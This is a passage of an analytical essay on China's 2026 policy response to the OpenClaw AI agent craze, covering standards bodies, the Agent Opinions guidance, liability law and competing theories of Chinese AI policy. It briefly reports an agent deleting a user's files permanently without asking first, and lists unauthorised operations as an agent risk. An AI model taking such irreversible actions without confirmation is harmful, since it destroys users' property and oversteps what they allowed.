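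OpenClaw may have affected when TC260 announced its AI safety working group, but it probably did not create the need for one. The committee announced the group on 20 March, at the height of the official warnings, and gave CNCERT and CAICT each a vice-chair. But the group covers AI safety as a whole, which another group had previously handled along with quantum computing and other new technologies. Agents were one of six priority areas that TC260 listed in April.

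The Agent Opinions are the most important uncertain case. In the official question-and-answer text, a CAC official traced them to AI Plus and mentioned mobile assistants and cloud-based agents, but not OpenClaw. *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) reports that the CAC listed privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and malfunctions as risks. These closely resemble the March warnings, but any expert on agents could have named them a year earlier. Three national bodies would normally need more than two months to agree on a document covering nineteen fields, so they probably started work on it before the craze.

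AI Safety in China predicted in the spring that the episode would "significantly accelerate" standards already in preparation. A mandatory standard was approved by late July, which fits that prediction, although nobody has published an earlier schedule to compare it with. The newsletter also said in the spring that an industry standard on Model Context Protocol security was already being drafted, but months later MIIT was consulting on a plan for a standard on the same subject. If these were the same project, OpenClaw did little to speed it up.

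### Who is liable for what an agent does?

No Chinese rule yet specifically settles who is liable for what an agent does. Reed Smith writes that the agent's developer, the model provider, the company that deploys the agent and the employee who uses it might share liability, but that current law gives no "clear-cut answers" about which of them should pay. In July Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, said that who is responsible when agents sign contracts or carry out transactions by themselves is an unsolved problem, Xinhua reported. He called for clear boundaries between the duties of those who develop, deploy and operate agents.

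The Agent Opinions leave much of the question to private agreements. Item 13 calls for platforms and service providers to write fair rules and user agreements defining each side's rights and responsibilities. Large companies can negotiate these terms, and Reed Smith advises its clients to ask for compensation clauses and guarantees against back doors. Individuals who download an agent usually have to accept the supplier's terms.

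China's Civil Code sets some limits on those agreements. A contract cannot excuse a company for property damage that it causes deliberately or through gross negligence. Luo could argue that Tencent was grossly negligent in releasing an agent that could permanently erase files without asking first. Tencent could answer that Luo had given the agent access to the folder and should have kept a backup, or that the model had made an unpredictable mistake. A court could decide such a case without a law specific to agents, but neither side could be confident of the outcome.

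Liability is clearer for the loan agent because the applicant deals with the bank, which would struggle to blame its software for an unlawful refusal or a leak of personal data. The bank could then try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. Liability is most uncertain when people run agents for themselves, as OpenClaw's users do, because no business stands between them and the developers.

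New legislation could eventually fill the gap. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it sets no detailed duties for companies. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on AI laws. A model law proposed by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would extend duties to monitor and control extreme risks to cover agents. Even the planned mandatory standard would mainly set requirements for how suppliers build agents. A breach could help a customer prove that a supplier was at fault, but the standard would not by itself determine how Tencent, the model's maker and Luo should divide the loss.

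## Which account of Chinese AI policy fits the episode?

By December 2026 Beijing had kept OpenClaw off many state computers, let cities advertise subsidies for it and issued guidance on agents that carried no penalties. Scholars and analysts offer at least four explanations for this sort of behaviour:

- Policy swings between control and growth as leaders gain or lose confidence.
- The central government lets cities experiment, then spreads what works and corrects what doesn't.
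- The state closes its own networks and leaves the market open.
- Technology moves faster than regulators, who react late.

The idea of a closed state and an open market best explains the events of March, though Beijing seems to have cared more about whether someone supervised an agent than about who used it. Slow rule-making explains more of what followed.

### Leaders' confidence

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan set out the theory of swings in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). When China's leaders think the country is behind in technology, they loosen controls and use technology to raise growth. When they feel strong, they tighten. Singer and Sheehan divide AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

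| Period | China's position in AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, with a lead in facial recognition | Rebound to 8.4 percent growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, then high youth unemployment | Looser rules |
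| Since early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek | Weak | Uncertain |

The generative AI rules of 2023 are a good example. The CAC's April draft required companies to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the CAC published a milder version in July. The years before 2020 fit the theory less well, because policy was loose even though the economy was growing steadily. In those years, leaders' view of Chinese technology seems to have mattered more than the growth rate.

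This theory is difficult to test on OpenClaw. Since DeepSeek's success, Chinese technology has looked strong and the economy weak, so the two influences push policy in opposite directions. The Carnegie Endowment paper fairly concludes that Beijing's next moves are harder than ever to anticipate, but that means a crackdown, a subsidy or both at once would have fitted the theory.

The Agent Opinions suggest that the weak economy had the greater influence, since they promote agents in nineteen fields and impose no penalties. The order of the signatures is weaker evidence. Singer and Sheehan treat it as a sign of bureaucratic influence, and note that the National Development and Reform Commission signed the softened 2023 rules second, after the CAC. Geopolitechs lists the signatories of the Agent Opinions with the CAC first and the Commission second.

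Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. Longgang's draft subsidies and Bloomberg's report of the notices came four days apart. Leaders' confidence probably did not change much in between, so a cycle that lasts years cannot explain opposite policies in the same week.

Confidence may explain more about Beijing's control over AI engineers and companies. Singer and Sheehan reported that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. The order to reverse the sale of Manus seems to fit the same pattern of holding on to valuable people and companies while leaving most users of agents alone.

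### Officials who do too little, then too much

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who wrote a book on how China regulates big technology companies, also describes a cycle but explains it through officials' careers. In Tech Policy Press' *How China Regulates Tech*, Zhang gives hierarchy, volatility and fragility as its three main features. Regulators answer to their superiors rather than the public. While leaders favour an industry, regulators avoid strict action that might seem to defy them. Once leaders signal a crackdown, regulators go too far to show loyalty and protect their agency's jurisdiction. Investors who remember the last crackdown then panic at any bad news.

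In 2024 Zhang told The Wire China that AI was at the very beginning of this cycle and predicted that regulators would protect the large AI companies. That prediction has been right so far for OpenClaw. No Chinese regulator appears to have fined Tencent or any other company over a product based on it, even after complaints like Luo's.

Zhang's ideas about bureaucratic territory may also explain why CNCERT, MIIT and the ministries of public security and state security all published overlapping advice within about a week. An agency that stayed silent might have lost its claim to regulate AI agents later.

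Two facts fit Zhang's account less well. Zhang placed MIIT in a "pro-growth faction" that competed with the more restrictive CAC, yet MIIT issued the earliest of the main warnings and the most detailed advice. Investors were also less fragile than Zhang's model implies, since shares in Tencent and MiniMax fell on the day of Bloomberg's report but still ended the week higher.

### Cities as laboratories

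The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann views inconsistent policy more favourably. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), he called the Chinese method "foresighted tinkering" in the "shadow of hierarchy". Central leaders set broad aims and local officials try different ways of meeting them. Senior leaders then decide which results to protect, spread or stop. Local officials can even defend an unapproved trial as a search for ways to meet a goal in a central plan.

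Heilmann's main example is the reform of state-owned companies. Small trials began in the mid-1980s and many seemed to fail, but officials learned from them what reform would cost and what to avoid. Beijing drew on those lessons when outside shocks, such as the Asian financial crisis, pushed it into larger reforms.

Lu Xu, an expert on Chinese law at Lancaster University, applied this idea to OpenClaw in Domino Theory's *OpenClaw and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*. Xu said the central government sets the direction and the legal, ethical and political limits, while localities serve as testbeds. If so, we would expect Beijing to have tolerated the subsidies at first and later copied the more promising ones.

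Both things happened to some extent. On 14 March, three days after Bloomberg's story, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with the model company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the program for free, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, a Nikkei Asia story. No one is known to have stopped the district. By October, national employment policy supported the kind of AI entrepreneurship that cities had been subsidising.

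But an experiment requires someone to record the results, and there is little sign that anyone is doing so. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of the local measures were "simply following the trend". The official's city had an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing its own OpenClaw policies, although the province as a whole had little basis for an AI industry. The same government had, in Nikkei Asia's words, "frantically" promoted DeepSeek a year earlier, but now mostly used ByteDance's Doubao. This is only one anonymous official's account, but similar offers from so many districts look more like imitation than a search for what works.

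Later research on Chinese policy fits that official's experience better than Heilmann's original theory does. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, found that under Xi a central document often comes first and permits local governments to write their own versions. AI Plus was that document for Longgang and Wuxi. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, a study of two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, goes further and concludes that pressure from above has made experimentation an immediate obligation rather than a choice. The eastern official described such pressure in the KrASIA article, saying that a government that did not keep talking about AI might seem to be falling behind.

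Even careful trials can mislead the central government. *Policy Experimentation in China*, which uses data on trials since 1980, finds that more than 80 percent of them favoured places with more developed economies. Local politicians also spent extra resources to make their trials succeed, and the rest of the country could not match that spending. Beijing did not fully allow for either problem. Longgang, where Huawei has its headquarters, is clearly a favoured place. If agents did well there, Beijing would still know little about how they would do in a poor inland county.

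It may be too early to reject the idea of experiments entirely. Heilmann points out that researchers cannot observe policy learning as it happens and can only infer it later from changes in policy. But Longgang does not appear to have adopted its OpenClaw measures, and if it never paid the subsidies, Beijing cannot learn much from them.

### A closed state and an open market

The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke came close to this explanation in the Taipei Times in April. She thought Beijing's mixed signals made sense because China benefited from letting millions of people "stress-test a new class of software". Their use would create demand for tokens and give Chinese model companies feedback from messy real tasks, while state employees were told to stay away. She did not claim to know that anyone in Beijing had planned this.

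If Beijing did treat the two groups differently, it should have been strict with its own staff and permissive with everyone else, and in March it largely was. Around the time of the notices, MIIT and the Ministry of State Security both told the public how to use OpenClaw safely. Asia Times reported both the security ministry's advice and the instructions to government bodies, state companies and schools to avoid the program altogether. This explanation doesn't require a master plan, because employers often set stricter rules for their own computers than for other people's.

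Futian's "Government Lobster" fits this account least well, and two state banks also announced agents. The Agent Opinions later called for agents in government services, courts and public safety, so Beijing evidently did not want to keep them out of state institutions.

The explanation works better if the boundary was between supervised and unsupervised agents. A clerk who downloads OpenClaw onto an office computer decides alone what it can read, whereas Futian's staff made the final decisions and Postal Savings Bank limits what its agent can access. The March notices that allowed OpenClaw with prior approval also fit, because requiring approval lets the employer impose conditions. The outright bans fit less well, although a ban is the easiest rule for a manager to enforce quickly.

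Beijing was also willing to restrict private use for reasons other than protecting state secrets. Rules on human-like AI, which concerned addiction and emotional dependence, led Doubao and Qwen to withdraw custom agents from ordinary users in July.

### Regulators who arrive late

A simpler explanation may be that people were adopting agents faster than regulators could respond, as Kendra Schaefer said in March. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Angela Zhang gives one reason regulators can fall behind. Information can travel poorly through China's rigid hierarchy, so they tend to wait until a problem is serious and changing course is harder. Zhang warned that a lax approach to AI "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow."

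Beijing has certainly been slow to make binding rules on agents. The Agent Opinions appeared after interest in OpenClaw had begun to collapse, and no Chinese rule yet specifically covers who should pay when someone like Luo loses files. Alfred Wu of the National University of Singapore told Domino Theory that a ministry would issue a regulation at some point. The Agent Opinions came from that level of government, but they are guidance rather than regulation.

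Warnings came much faster. MIIT's database published its first warning a month before the craze. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) reports that TC260 released its draft guide for organisations on 31 March. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) notes that China has generally moved faster than other countries on AI rules. Regulators therefore noticed the danger early and could describe it in detail, but they were slow to decide what anyone had to do about it.

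Some of that delay may have been deliberate. Qiheng Chen, a fellow at the Asia Society, told Domino Theory that Beijing wanted to leave enough space for innovation and adoption, and that regulation could follow "once the technology settles into the next phase". Xu described how rules can gain authority in stages, starting as a ministry's measures, then becoming State Council regulations and finally a law. Early rules issued by a ministry are easy to change if they prove unpopular.

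Outsiders can't easily tell deliberate patience from ordinary slowness, but a few delays are hard to explain as patience. For example, TC260's guide has no known final version eight months after the draft. The guide is voluntary and would help employers use agents safely, so Beijing had little to gain by leaving it unfinished.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they cover different periods and different officials. A weak economy could explain why Beijing wanted agents to spread in 2026, and concern for state data could explain why it restricted unsupervised copies in March. Cities could meanwhile have been competing for credit. All of this could have happened without officials in Shenzhen and Beijing agreeing on a plan.

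Two pairs of explanations conflict. In one pair, the lack of binding rules in March may have been a deliberate attempt to leave room for experiments, or regulators may have been outpaced. Deliberate experimentation would also require someone to study the results. The slow work on standards and the weak evidence that anyone evaluated the results both favour the explanation that regulators were outpaced, though neither rules out some deliberate waiting.

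The theory of swings, which explains policy by leaders' confidence, and the explanation based on the division between state and market lead to different predictions if China's economy recovers while its AI companies remain strong. Under the theory of swings, Beijing should tighten control over private users and the companies that serve them. If Beijing was mainly protecting the state's own networks, private users should see little change. The OpenClaw episode was not a real test of these predictions because China's economy was weak in 2026.

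### One policy or improvisation?

Some analysts see no real conflict between promotion and control. Geopolitechs describes China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way", rather than pausing until rules are ready. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the Agent Opinions part of a "familiar dual-track playbook", in which Beijing speeds up development and strengthens security at the same time. On this view, subsidies increase the use of agents, warnings encourage caution, and regulators write firmer rules as problems appear.

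Chinese officials have an argument for treating these aims as one. If falling behind America is itself a danger, promoting agents is a security policy. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who titled an analysis of the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

Heilmann's work offers a reply, though it was written long before OpenClaw. Two economists had argued that China could keep reforms in different institutions compatible with one another. Heilmann objected that this treats the government as a "super-coordinator" that knows all its options and has settled goals. Chinese reform was usually piecemeal and unsynchronised, though its results can easily look planned in hindsight. Its strength was that officials could seize on unexpected solutions.

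The events of March support Heilmann's objection. *China's OpenClaw boom* observed at the time that the central authorities had issued no unified policy. The notices gave different instructions to different employers, and Longgang's draft had almost no security conditions. A government that had planned to "deploy first, govern along the way" could have included such conditions from the start. The phrase describes the May document better than the confusion that preceded it.

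Only part of the policy was improvised. In August 2025, before OpenClaw appeared, the State Council had already asked officials to allow trial and error with AI and to build risk warning systems. Officials had to work out how to combine these aims after the craze began.

Putting promotion and control in one document does not remove the conflict between them. Requiring a person to confirm every deletion would have protected Luo's files, but it also makes an agent slower and less useful. Whatever the policy was called, the two aims would have been incompatible for a state-owned company that could claim Longgang's voucher but could not install OpenClaw.

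### An advantage or a weakness for China?

CFR treats the OpenClaw craze as evidence of a Chinese advantage. It attributes that advantage to fierce competition between platforms, "a coordinated regulatory apparatus" and a public that is comfortable with technology. The shopping site Tmall reported a 40 percent rise in computer sales in March, as people bought machines for their agents. In an American poll, by contrast, 68 percent of respondents said they distrusted AI acting on their behalf. CFR also suggests that Chinese regulators could make agents more useful by forcing rival apps to work together, as MIIT pressed Tencent and Alibaba to do in 2021.

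Chinese companies released many agents within weeks, which is strong evidence for competition. The evidence for coordination is weaker, given the mixture of notices and the overlapping advice. Capelouto reported that China had lost its lead in installations by September.

The advantage could still outlast OpenClaw. Tech Buzz China (2026), in *The Hundred Shrimp War*, argued in April that developments in China were "more structural — and more permanent" than an attempt to catch up with Silicon Valley. Tencent's later success with WorkBuddy supports this, because companies can keep what they learned about selling agents even if customers abandon OpenClaw. CFR itself cautions that fast adoption does not automatically give China the power to set global standards.

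Sruthi Kalyani, a policy fellow at the Indian Institute of Science, sees the same speed as a weakness, arguing in *Raising a Lobster* (2026) that adoption outran oversight. Kalyani attributes the rush partly to pressure from high youth unemployment, an ageing workforce, and cloud companies with more computing power than their chatbots could use. Kalyani also calls Beijing's attempt to combine agents with political control "a contradiction in terms", because the openness that makes agents powerful is what the Party fears most.

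The point about oversight is well supported, but the contradiction is less clear. Beijing worried partly that data might go abroad, and Chinese companies could address much of that concern by running agents with their own models on servers in China, a solution Kalyani also describes. An agent that sorts invoices on a Tencent server is open enough to be useful without obviously weakening the Party's control. A program that anyone can alter and run at home is harder to supervise, but most Chinese users wanted convenience, and many moved to company products.

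Public enthusiasm can also be a strength or a weakness. The Wire China cites surveys in which Chinese consumers were more optimistic about AI than people elsewhere, and says they had appeared less concerned about its safety. Consumers with these attitudes will try a new agent quickly, but some will give it access to files they haven't backed up.

CFR counts competition between local governments as help for entrepreneurs, but it worries Scott Singer. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, an essay about AI Plus in general, he warns that cities short of money could waste it on "involution", a Chinese term for competition so intense that it stops being productive. The near-identical offers of March look like an early case, but nobody can say how much districts wasted because there is no record of what they paid.

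Singer worries more about what happens if the plan works. A student who enters university at 18 could find at 22 that AI has transformed their whole field, and a government that relies on education to give young people a fair chance would have to deal with their disappointment. The faster agents spread through offices, the less time Beijing has to create other work for those graduates. CFR's case for a Chinese advantage rests on the speed of deployment, so CFR and Singer could both be right.
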